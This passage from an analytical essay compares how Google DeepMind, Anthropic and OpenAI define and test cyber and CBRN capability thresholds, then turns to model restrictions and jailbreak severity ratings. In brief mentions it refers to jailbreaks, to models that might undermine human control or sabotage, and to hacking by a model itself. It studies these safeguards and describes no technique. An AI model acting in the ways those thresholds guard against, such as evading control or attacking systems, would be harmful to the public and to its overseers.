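Two assessors might disagree about individual costs, but they could compare their figures stage by stage and see where they differed. They would also have to agree on what counts as a cost. Wages and computing bills do, but it is less clear how to price the risk of prison. Even so, the threshold is fairly testable because it has a number, a fixed baseline and examples of the targets, and it is the most precise cyber uplift threshold that Google has published.

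A tenfold cut in price matters more for some attacks than for others, however. A fall from $1 million to $100,000 lets many more criminal groups afford an attack, while a fall from $1 billion to $100 million still leaves it too expensive for almost everyone except states. Google wrote in version 2.0 that it was unclear to what extent reaching a CCL would translate into real-world harm.

### Expected harm in versions 3.0 and 3.1

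In version 3.0 Google replaced the two cyber thresholds with one about harm. Google DeepMind (2025) attributed the revision partly to lessons from applying the earlier versions. A model now reaches the cyber CCL if it provides "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Uplift is sufficient if it leads to that much harm, so whether a model reaches the CCL depends entirely on the estimate of harm.

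That estimate requires much more than a test of the model. Laboratory tests can help estimate the chance of success and the cost of an attempt. But Anterola and colleagues' formula also requires the number of attempts, which depends on who the attackers are, what they want and what holds them back.

In an example with invented numbers, attackers make two attempts a year at a very serious kind of attack. A quarter of the attempts succeed and each success does $2 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. A new model then cuts the cost of an attempt tenfold and changes nothing else. One assessor assumes that the attackers will spend as much as before and make 20 attempts, which adds $9 billion a year. Another assumes that few groups want to provoke a government, however little an attack costs, and expects three attempts, which adds $500 million. The assessors agree about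 what the model can do, but their estimates of the added harm differ by a factor of 18.

They also don't know how much harm counts as "severe", because Google, unlike OpenAI, gives no figures. If Google meant $1 billion a year, the two assessors in the example would reach opposite verdicts. If it meant hundreds of billions, which is OpenAI's figure for economic damage, both would conclude that the model had not reached the CCL.

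Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It also says that estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks are highly uncertain because there is so little data. There is far more data on cyberattacks, but little on severe ones.

The change of baseline, by itself, makes the threshold easier to reach. In version 2.0 Google compared a model with the AI tools of 2024, but since version 3.0 it has compared models with a world without generative AI. If the tools of 2024 had halved the cost of an attack and a new model cut it to a tenth of the original, the new model's contribution would be fivefold on the older baseline and tenfold on the current one.

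Once a model has reached the CCL, Google may consider what other public models can do when deciding whether it can release the model. If a rival is as capable and has few safeguards, Google may judge that its own release adds little risk. This comparison can affect how strong the safeguards have to be, but not whether the model is dangerous enough to need the process, which depends on the baseline.

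Version 3.0 also has no separate threshold for attacks on weakly defended organisations. If a model let criminals run ransomware attacks on 50,000 small firms, at an average loss of $20,000 each, the losses would total $1 billion, but no single attack would have a high impact. Assessors might disagree about whether to apply "high impact" to the total or to each attack, which would exclude them all. Under version 2.0, a model that made such attacks drastically cheaper would have reached the autonomy threshold regardless of the total loss.

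Like OpenAI's, the current wording has the advantage that Google cannot miss a danger by naming the wrong attacker. It covers large numbers of amateurs as well as a small group of experts because it concerns total harm.

Google would have to publish a figure for severe harm and the scenarios it uses to calculate harm for the threshold to be testable. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers write detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the flaws and techniques used, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. In version 3.1, Google reports that it has developed specific scenarios for each kind of risk, so it has presumably chosen some attackers. If so, its calculation of harm depends on attackers that the threshold doesn't name, and an outsider who chose different ones could reach a different conclusion from the same test results.

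### Attackers elsewhere in version 3.1

Google still names an attacker in its CBRN threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to add expected harm at severe scale. Google doesn't define "low to medium resourced", but it says such actors are unlikely to threaten the model's weights as seriously as a group of about ten professional hackers with up to $1 million (RAND's OC3 class). The comparison is only a rough guide to their resources, since a group could have plenty of money for a biological weapon and still be poor at hacking.

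Naming the attacker affects what Google reports. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) judges the model's CBRN answers by whether low- to medium-resourced attackers could act on them. It says outside testers found that the model saved technically trained users some time but had minimal and sometimes negative value for people with less training. It also considers early results from a randomised laboratory trial with novices. Its cyber results have no comparable breakdown by type of attacker.

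Version 3.1 also contains a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that is significant but not severe. Google has set one TCL for CBRN, which again refers to low- to medium-resourced actors, and another for models that might undermine human control. It has set none for cyber, though it may add more TCLs later. A model that greatly increased ordinary cybercrime without causing severe harm would therefore not reach any cyber threshold in the framework.

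The framework mentions states in connection with the cyber CCL only as possible thieves of the model weights. In explaining its choice of security level, not in the threshold itself, Google writes that models able to help greatly with cyberattacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors". Google does not recommend the security needed to stop a determined state. It argues that automated defences and other adaptations would limit the damage from a theft, so the benefit of stronger protection probably would not justify the harm to innovation.

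Google recommended RAND's security level 2 in version 3.0 and its own level, "2+", in version 3.1. The additional measures are meant to guard against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". They may include background checks, round-the-clock incident response and exercises that simulate well-resourced attackers. Google did not change the cyber CCL itself, so a model that had reached it under version 3.0 would need better protection under version 3.1 even if its capabilities stayed the same.

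### How Google tests Gemini models

Google's threshold now concerns harm, but its published tests still estimate attackers' costs. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google says the overall aim of the tests is to find out how much the model would reduce costs, on average, for people attempting high-impact attacks. The test design draws on a 2025 paper by Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who look for the costly stages of real attacks because AI could save attackers the most at those stages. They distinguish three dangers: AI might enable more people to launch sophisticated attacks, increase the speed and scale of attacks, or create new risks through autonomous agents. Cost estimates are best suited to assessing the second danger.

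For Gemini 3 Pro, Google began with more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. They included targeted ransomware, data theft, espionage by states, attacks on infrastructure and worms (programs that spread by themselves). It divided each attack into seven phases:

- reconnaissance, or studying the target
- weaponisation, or preparing the malicious software
- delivery of the software to the target
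- exploitation of a flaw
- installation of a lasting foothold
- command and control, or directing the machines from outside
- actions on objectives, such as theft or sabotage

For each case, Google asked one or two experts what every phase had cost, and estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. These estimates correspond to the cᵢ and aᵢ in the formula above. With so few experts per case, other experts could easily give different figures, particularly for espionage, where attackers' budgets aren't public.

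Google then tested whether the model had four skills that the attacks required: gathering information, developing tools, using existing tools and remaining hidden during and after an operation. Google and an outside company built 50 challenges on these skills, of which 12 are "hard", meaning suitable for an experienced professional. Each challenge covers a single bottleneck, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw.

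Google expected these challenges to become too easy for models, so it had the same company help build a harder set. In each of the 13 newer challenges, the model has to complete a whole simulated attack with several stages. It might have to study a network, exploit a flaw to get in, map what it finds inside and then exploit something else. The newer set covers all seven attack patterns that Rodriguez and colleagues identified.

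During a test, the model can run commands and Python scripts and search the web, and the supporting software prompts it to review and adjust its plan. Google gives it between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. This lenient scoring is cautious about safety, but the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt has about a 10 percent chance of solving the challenge in 10 attempts and about an 87 percent chance in 200. Failures are also more informative after many attempts. At 95 percent confidence, 10 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 26 percent, while 200 failures limit it to about 1.5 percent.

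Whether one success in 200 should count depends partly on the attack. Someone developing an exploit on their own computer can fail 199 times without consequences, but someone trying to get into a bank's network would probably be noticed long before then.

Cybersecurity experts review the results and decide whether the model has reached the CCL. Google also commissions tests from outside groups. These groups found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at certain tasks, such as basic reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code), but had more trouble with hard tasks.

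### Scores and verdicts

The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges. Google decided that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the "alert threshold" for cyber uplift, a warning level that a model should reach before the CCL, but not the CCL itself. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) dates from August, so Google made both decisions under version 2.0 of the framework, when the CCL still required a tenfold cut in costs.

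Gemini 3 Pro, which Google assessed in November 2025 under version 3.0, solved 11 of the 12 challenges. It solved two of these with a shortcut the designers had not intended, but Google's experts counted them after examining the transcripts and concluding that the model could probably have solved both properly. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the newer set's 13 challenges from start to finish. Google concluded that this model, too, had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, and kept additional safeguards in place as a precaution.

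Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) likewise reports that the model had reached the alert threshold but did not provide the uplift required for the CCL. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reproduces the passage in a regulatory analysis.

These verdicts are hard to compare because Google kept the label "Cyber uplift level 1" when it changed the definition from a tenfold cut in costs to severe expected harm. "Not reached" therefore meant something different for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for Gemini 3 Pro. A citation of a Gemini verdict needs to give the framework version as well as the model.

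Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero is also less conclusive than it looks, because the CCL concerns uplift, which includes help to people, while the 13 challenges measure whether the model can finish an attack alone. A model that completed four of the five stages in every challenge but always got stuck on the same one would score 0 of 13. If the stages took equal amounts of work, a criminal team that could do the missing stage by hand would save 80 percent of its labour. Google says that partial automation can also reduce attackers' costs, so its experts may well have considered partial progress, but the published score doesn't show partial progress.

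Google's Gemini 4 Argon report, published in October 2026, has separate parts on the cybersecurity threat models, the assessment against the CCL and the outside tests. Elsewhere, Google examines whether Argon's safeguards cover cyber misuse and how well they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's restrictions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the company's approach to a wider audience.

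The Gemini 3 results are not a sound basis for inferring Argon's verdict. By the time Argon appeared, the zero on the end-to-end challenges was almost a year old, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic had since completed the 32-step simulated network attack. Google has also released newer models. Two weeks after Argon, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a stronger model and advertised its abilities in cybersecurity and on long tasks. Gemini 3 Pro had failed to complete a long sequence of steps. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) followed in November with a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis.

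### What a passed alert threshold shows

Google tests models only at intervals, so a model could become dangerous between two assessments. The alert threshold is meant to give warning before that happens. In version 1.0, Google aimed to test its models whenever their "effective compute" had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Effective compute combines a model's size, data, computing power and algorithmic improvements into one measure. Google meant to design the tests so that a model would pass them before it came within one of these intervals of the CCL.

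With a margin like this, assessors learn more when a model stays below the alert threshold than when it crosses it. If the tests work as intended, a model below the threshold is at least one testing interval away from the CCL. When a model crosses the threshold, Google has to investigate further to find out whether it is just short of the CCL, beyond it or still far from it.

Google has since dropped the figures. Version 3.1 describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than CCLs and allows them to include expert opinion and other information as well as test scores. Passing one means a model may reach the CCL before the next assessment. According to Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had passed the cyber alert threshold by August 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had still not reached the CCL in February 2026. If those assessments are right, the gap was more than marginal, because the alert came at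 least six months and two assessed models before the CCL.

The alert also doesn't measure how quickly models improve after they pass it. Google reached the same conclusion about models that solved 6 of the hard challenges and one that solved 11. With only one challenge left unsolved, the older set could not measure much further progress, so Google had to rely on the newer set to judge how far Gemini 3 Pro was from the CCL. The model solved none of the 13 challenges in that set, which made the decision fairly easy. If a model solved five, experts would have to estimate how much harm it could do, and the CCL's wording sets no score to guide them.

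Revising the framework can also change whether a model triggers an alert. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for CBRN, and at first Google could not rule out that it had reached the CCL. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold. Google explains that version 3.0 of the framework is better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be true, but it means the lack of an alert is not evidence that the newer model is less capable.

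Google may also move an alert threshold if models pass it while they are still far from the CCL and their risks remain acceptable. This is sensible to a point, because an alert that every new model sets off stops being useful. But Google sets the threshold, judges how far a model is from the CCL and decides whether to move the threshold, and outsiders cannot easily check these decisions without its harm estimates.

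If Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model accordingly and applies safeguards as if it had. OpenAI did much the same when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it only works if assessors know what they are trying to rule out. They could have ruled out a tenfold cut in costs by showing that too much of the work still required people. To rule out severe expected harm, they have to show that no plausible group of attackers would use the model often enough and successfully enough to cause it, and Google's framework does not specify which groups to consider.

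## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: defined actors for biological weapons, no cyber threshold

In its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic specifies how educated the attacker is and, in one case, how much money the attacker has. It has no threshold for hacking. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, before any other company had a frontier safety framework. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest.

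The table shows how Anthropic has treated cyber since version 2.0 and which attacker it names in the more demanding of its two weapons thresholds.

| Version | Cyber | Attacker in the more demanding weapons threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Listed for investigation | Threshold not yet added |
| 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | Listed for investigation | "Moderately resourced state programs" |
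| 3.0 to 3.2, February to April 2026 | None | "Moderately resourced expert-backed teams", as an example |
| 3.3 and 3.4, May and July 2026 | None | "A well-resourced team", with footnotes |

### Cyber operations in versions 2.0 to 2.2

Version 2.0 had capability thresholds for helping to make CBRN weapons and for automating AI research. Anthropic grouped the required safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added protection against persistent misusers and most thieves outside governments. Anthropic set no threshold for cyber operations. The 2024 commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that the policy listed them only as requiring "significant investigation".

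Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the cyber entry, which described the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic's examples were discovering new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware and running extensive, hard-to-detect network intrusions.

This description was about as precise as OpenAI's High threshold. It included no attacker or baseline, and Anthropic did not define "significantly" or "sophisticated". But the word "enhance" meant that it clearly covered a model that helps skilled people without replacing them, which OpenAI's wording covers only on a generous reading. It is less clear whether "destructive" covered espionage. Secretly copying a ministry's files destroys nothing, but one of Anthropic's examples is an undetected intrusion.

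The entry committed Anthropic to little. Anthropic promised to consult experts, to test models before or after release, and to document any important results. It hoped to publish updates about every six months. It also promised to consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments" for models with advanced cyber abilities, but did not commit to using them. Even if Anthropic had found that a model did everything in the description, it could have released the model with ASL-2 safeguards, provided that the model was below the other thresholds.

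If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a weapons threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The policy had no such rule for hacking. Anthropic said it did not yet know where to set a cyber threshold or which safeguards the threshold should require. It also said stronger safeguards might not be needed, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. It planned to answer these questions in a later version of the policy.

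### The removal of cyber in version 3.0

Anthropic instead deleted the cyber entry. The table of thresholds in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four rows: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Version 3.4 has the same four rows, with the sabotage row renamed.

Anthropic also changed what it commits to do when a model crosses a threshold. It had previously promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Since version 3.0, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote that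 he expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments".

A cyber row in the new table would therefore bind Anthropic less than a cyber threshold in version 2.2 would have, but it would require Anthropic to report on cyber threats. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) promised to make its decisions more transparent, and it now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover at least the threats in the table and discuss whether Anthropic's models have crossed the thresholds. Anthropic can currently choose whether to include cyber.

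Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still covers hacking indirectly. The sabotage row covers AI systems that could make a later global catastrophe much more likely, and a model might do this partly by exploiting security flaws in the organisation that uses it. In the row on automated research, Anthropic recommends that developers show that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, which would presumably include a catastrophic cyberattack. But this recommendation applies only once a model can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, regardless of its hacking ability.

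Anthropic describes hackers in more detail when it considers who might steal its models. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) explains that ASL-3 security is not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, sophisticated insiders, or about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop new attacks using zero-days. If a model made zero-day exploits easy to develop, many more groups might be able to carry out attacks that ASL-3 was not designed to stop. A cyber threshold would give Anthropic a fixed point at which to reconsider its assumption that there are about ten such groups.

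### Possible reasons for leaving cyber out

Anthropic's changelog describes version 3.0 as a "comprehensive rewrite" and does not mention cyber. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, notes that the policy does not explain the removal of cyber. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may now think cyber risks are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

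Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk fits this suggestion because it refers to the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A cyberattack that cost $300 billion would qualify as severe under OpenAI's framework but might not destabilise global systems.

In the February Risk Report, Anthropic says it chooses its priority threats by considering how large and how likely the damage is, how much AI adds to the danger, whether the scenario is plausible given history, and how hard it would be to notice the threat early and respond. It gives biological and chemical weapons priority partly because robust defences against them are difficult to build, and contrasts them with cyberattacks, which people can defend against.

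Some of these criteria favour leaving cyber out. Cyberattacks are common, but none has done nearly as much damage as a major pandemic. Anthropic gives chemical weapons lower priority than biological ones because attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, and defenders could notice the early ones. The same reasoning could apply to most cybercrime, but it is less convincing for a single attack that disabled many power grids at once.

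The criterion about what AI adds supports including cyber. Anthropic explains in the same report that it stopped focusing on radiological and nuclear weapons because their makers mainly lack materials, whereas knowledge can greatly speed up work on chemical and biological weapons. Hackers need hardly any special materials. They mostly lack knowledge and skilled labour, and a model can supply both.

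Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, finds the omission odd. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August 2026 Risk Report, he accepts that there is an argument that cyber risks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but he thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice. Anthropic largely does. It has restricted models because of their hacking ability, and it has cyber tiers in a separate framework for regulators. The omission is therefore weak evidence of how seriously Anthropic takes hacking. Its main effect is that readers cannot tell from the RSP when a model's hacking ability calls for stronger safeguards.

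### An attacker with an undergraduate degree

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons applies to a model that can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate STEM degree as an example of a basic technical background.

Assessors could easily agree on whether a person has such a degree. But the category is broad, because it includes software engineers as well as biologists, and a biologist would need much less help. The threshold also covers groups without specifying their size. A tester could address both problems by reporting what participants studied and testing individuals and teams separately.

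The February Risk Report describes a trial that measured this kind of help. Participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models, and a test group had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group scored 25 percent, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, plus or minus 13 points. All participants made critical errors.

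Opus 4 thus raised scores 2.53-fold, slightly below Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold of 2.8-fold. With a control score of 25 percent, that threshold equals a score of 70 percent, which is within the margin around Opus 4's result. Anthropic gave the model ASL-3 safeguards because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 raised scores only 1.7-fold and kept ASL-2 safeguards.

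A threshold set as a ratio depends heavily on the control group's score. If people using only the internet had scored 40 percent, a 2.8-fold increase would have required a score of 112 percent, so no model could have crossed the threshold. Testers would have to set a new ratio, or use a fixed score, whenever they recruited better participants or the internet became more helpful.

Anthropic says it is still unsure how useful its models would be to a real attacker over several months, partly because it does not know enough about attackers' characteristics and skills. Experts also disagree about how much practical laboratory experience matters, and Anthropic has to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks in its tests. Anthropic can use its definition of the attacker to decide whom to recruit for a trial, but the volunteers may still differ from people who would attempt an attack.

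### An attacker with millions of dollars

The threshold for novel weapons involves a much stronger attacker, a well-resourced team. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. With such a model, the team could design and deploy a weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

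Anthropic explains four of these terms in footnotes:

- A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading international programmes.
- The "small number" of specialists might be in the hundreds.
- "Otherwise" might mean a world in which the best available AI models are those of 2023.
- The weapons are ones that could cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

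These notes make the threshold much more specific than the word "well-resourced" alone would. The team's budget is roughly between those of RAND's OC3 and OC4 classes, whose upper limits are $1 million and $10 million. Unlike RAND, Anthropic does not specify the team's size or how long it has. Time could matter a good deal, because a team with ten years might be able to train its own specialist.

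Anthropic also gives most of the figures only as examples. "Hundreds" could mean 200 specialists or 900, and a model might match the 800th-best person in the field but fall far short of the 100th. The notes rule out some judgments but still leave room for reasonable disagreement.

### What the May 2026 revision changed

Anthropic introduced this wording in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) said the revision was meant to "better track the threat model of concern". In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", to make and use weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

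The new wording is clearer about what the model must do. Testers could give a harmless design problem to teams of recent PhDs. Some teams would have only the AI models of 2023, some would also have a leading specialist, and others would have the new model instead of the specialist. Suppose the teams score 35 out of 100 with only the 2023 models, 75 with the specialist and 50 with the new model. The new model clearly falls short under the new wording, because it doesn't replace the specialist. Under the old wording, assessors could disagree about whether the extra 15 points were significant help. They might not even have agreed on the baseline score of 35, because the old wording didn't specify a baseline year.

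The revision made the test clearer and changed which models would qualify. Weapons as harmful as COVID-19 now count, whereas previously they had to be far worse. But some kinds of help may no longer count. Mowshowitz objects that the new version considers only whether a model substitutes for scarce expertise. A model might instead help an ordinary team work through failed designs ten times faster until one succeeded. That would surely have been significant help under version 3.0, but under version 3.3 assessors could disagree about whether the added speed had substituted for scarce expertise.

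The attacker may have changed less than the label suggests. "Well-resourced" sounds stronger than "moderately resourced", but a team with $3 million and several recent PhDs could fit either description, so the change in label doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic stopped worrying about weaker teams. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 named state programmes, a reference Anthropic dropped in version 3.0.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on the updated threshold. But the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), a separate list of safety goals that it updated in October, still uses the older wording, referring to moderately resourced expert-backed teams and damage far beyond COVID-19. The RSP itself is therefore the better source to cite for Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

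Anthropic could write a cyber threshold in the same form. It might describe a team of ten competent hackers with $1 million who could use the model to break into fully updated phones, a task for which they would otherwise need to recruit one of a few hundred specialists. This threshold would be easier to test than the biological version, because testers can attack a real phone in a laboratory without endangering anyone.

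### The decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, citing a sharp increase in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through the Project Glasswing programme so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes these organisations as securing the most critical software.

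The RSP did not require Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, stated explicitly that Anthropic could pause development or deployment even when none of the policy's commitments required it. Anthropic regarded this as a clarification, since it had always been free to do so. Version 2.2 would not have required the restriction either. Mythos Preview probably fitted that version's description of cyber operations, but Anthropic had promised only to consider phased deployment and tiered access, and it adopted both after removing that promise from the policy.

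The evidence for a leap was stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws, as Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in June 2026 in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*

Finding flaws and writing exploits help different attackers. Developers often reveal a flaw when they publish a fix, so an attacker may lack only a working exploit. A model that is good at writing exploits could therefore help even modestly skilled criminals attack organisations that are slow to update. Attackers who target well-maintained systems usually need flaws that nobody has fixed, so a large improvement in finding flaws would help them more. Epoch AI's findings therefore support caution about Mythos Preview more than they support the idea that it made every hardened target vulnerable.

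The model was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, which also limits what restricting it can achieve. Developers that only kept up with the trend would have had similar models by about November 2026. OpenAI was faster, and by August it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. Withholding Mythos Preview could give defenders a head start, but they had to use that time to repair their systems. Anthropic (2026) launched the Anthropic Cyber Mission, a programme to support defenders, in October. It said then that the Glasswing partners had found many vulnerabilities, but acknowledged that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

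Anthropic mentions attackers in its announcements without sorting them into tiers. It refers to "malicious actors" in explaining why its public models block cyber work. Its Cyber Mission announcement describes state-sponsored adversaries who have spent years gaining footholds in important systems. The Frontier Safety Roadmap refers to sophisticated attempts to misuse Anthropic's models for espionage and sets a goal of investigating such attacks automatically. These remarks do not identify which attackers would have gained most from Mythos Preview.

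In practice, Anthropic controls access by deciding which users to trust. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. By October its public models blocked most cyber work, and security professionals could apply for one of three tiers of access with fewer restrictions. Because this system restricts everyone Anthropic has not verified, the company doesn't have to decide whether a novice or a state agency would gain more. However, the safeguards sometimes block legitimate users' harmless work.

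Without a cyber threshold, Anthropic could respond to an unexpected jump in ability without first debating whether it met a written definition. But outsiders with the same test results could not have told from the RSP that Mythos Preview needed restricting, and they cannot tell when a later model will.

The same problem arose in November 2026, when Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that the company wanted to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, a phrase that could cover attacks by users or by the model itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was prepared to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic may have good internal criteria for judging that progress, but the RSP contains no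 cyber threshold that anyone else could use to check the decision.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The scale measures how much a jailbreak reduces the expertise, time or resources that an attacker needs. RAND uses similar quantities to define its classes of operation, but Anthropic's scale measures a change in them, so it can apply to both beginners and professionals.

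The answer depends on what attackers can already do, which changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a component that a huge number of Java programs use to record events. An attacker could take over a vulnerable server by getting it to record a short piece of text. Working exploits spread within days of the flaw becoming public in December 2021.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an expert would have needed 300 hours in November 2021 to discover the flaw and write an exploit. A jailbreak that got a model to do this in an hour would have saved nearly all of that time and removed the need for an expert. A few months later, anyone could download an exploit in minutes, so a jailbreak that produced the same code would have saved an attacker almost nothing. A rating therefore needs a date, and raters may have to lower it as public tools improve.

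The rating, like a capability threshold, can also depend on which attacker the raters have in mind. For example, a jailbreak might let a beginner do in 40 hours what an expert does in 20. The jailbreak would greatly reduce the expertise required, but the expert would have no reason to use it.

A moving baseline makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak, because the developer needs to know what the jailbreak adds today. A fixed baseline, such as the 2023 one in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, is better for judging how much AI has added to the danger overall.

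## The frameworks OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for California and EU law

Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold, but the separate framework it wrote to comply with the law has cyber tiers. OpenAI also has a legal framework. One cyber tier in OpenAI's framework repeats the High threshold from the Preparedness Framework and adds "small organizations" as an attacker.

### What California and the EU require

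California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that there are about five to eight of them. Each must publish a framework describing how it identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, developers must also publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

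Developers set their own capability thresholds under SB 53, but the statute defines the harm. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The cyber clause covers a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A gang that did its own hacking and asked a model for advice would seem to fall outside this clause, however much the advice helped.

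The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Signatories must always assess four kinds of risk: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Code describes cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks. A model can add to this risk by lowering the barriers to entry for "malicious actors" or by increasing the impact attackers can have. Unlike California's clause, this description clearly includes help for human attackers. It covers both weak attackers, who face those barriers, and strong ones, who could do more damage, but it names no particular class of attacker.

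The Code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of what models can do. At least one tier must be beyond what their models have reached. Signatories decide the content of the tiers.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a public-domain template written for a hypothetical developer, shows what a measurable tier could look like. A model reaches the template's cyber tier if it can carry out damaging attacks by itself for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. METR measures this by whether the model solves, with 50 percent reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

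METR's tier doesn't name an attacker, but two assessors with the same challenges and time estimates would probably agree on whether a model had reached it. They might disagree about whether solving eight-hour challenges makes a model capable of damaging attacks. METR cautions that the template may not fully comply with the Code and isn't necessarily what METR considers a good framework.

### OpenAI's three cyber tiers

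OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. It is the company's official framework under SB 53. For the EU, it is a public summary of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework, so the full version may define the tiers in more detail.

At Tier 1, a model offers no more than public resources do, or gives "material technical assistance" to attacks that use known methods. OpenAI's examples range from general questions about attack methods to coordinated campaigns against several organisations. The Preparedness Framework has had no comparable level since OpenAI dropped Low and Medium in 2025.

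A Tier 2 model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. The rest of the description, including the two examples of automation, comes from the High threshold. OpenAI added the type of attacker and the amount of help, but it doesn't define "small" or "substantial".

A further column of examples makes Tier 2 harder to interpret. It describes a model that can scale up existing attacks, show technical novelty, run stealthy or aggressive campaigns, and operate consistently. OpenAI joins these abilities with "and", so an assessor could read the whole list as a requirement. A model that only scaled up existing attacks would then not reach Tier 2, even though it could fit the description beside the examples.

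Tier 3 names no attacker and has the same two conditions as the Critical threshold, so a model that is Critical under the Preparedness Framework should also be in Tier 3. That would include OpenAI's Astra, which became Critical in September. Tier 3 is the highest of the three cyber tiers, and the Code requires a tier that OpenAI's models have not reached, so OpenAI would then need to add a fourth.

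OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but the published descriptions contain no score, number of targets or size of uplift. As under the Preparedness Framework, the final decision is a "holistic judgment". METR's eight-hour tier is much closer to something an outsider could measure.

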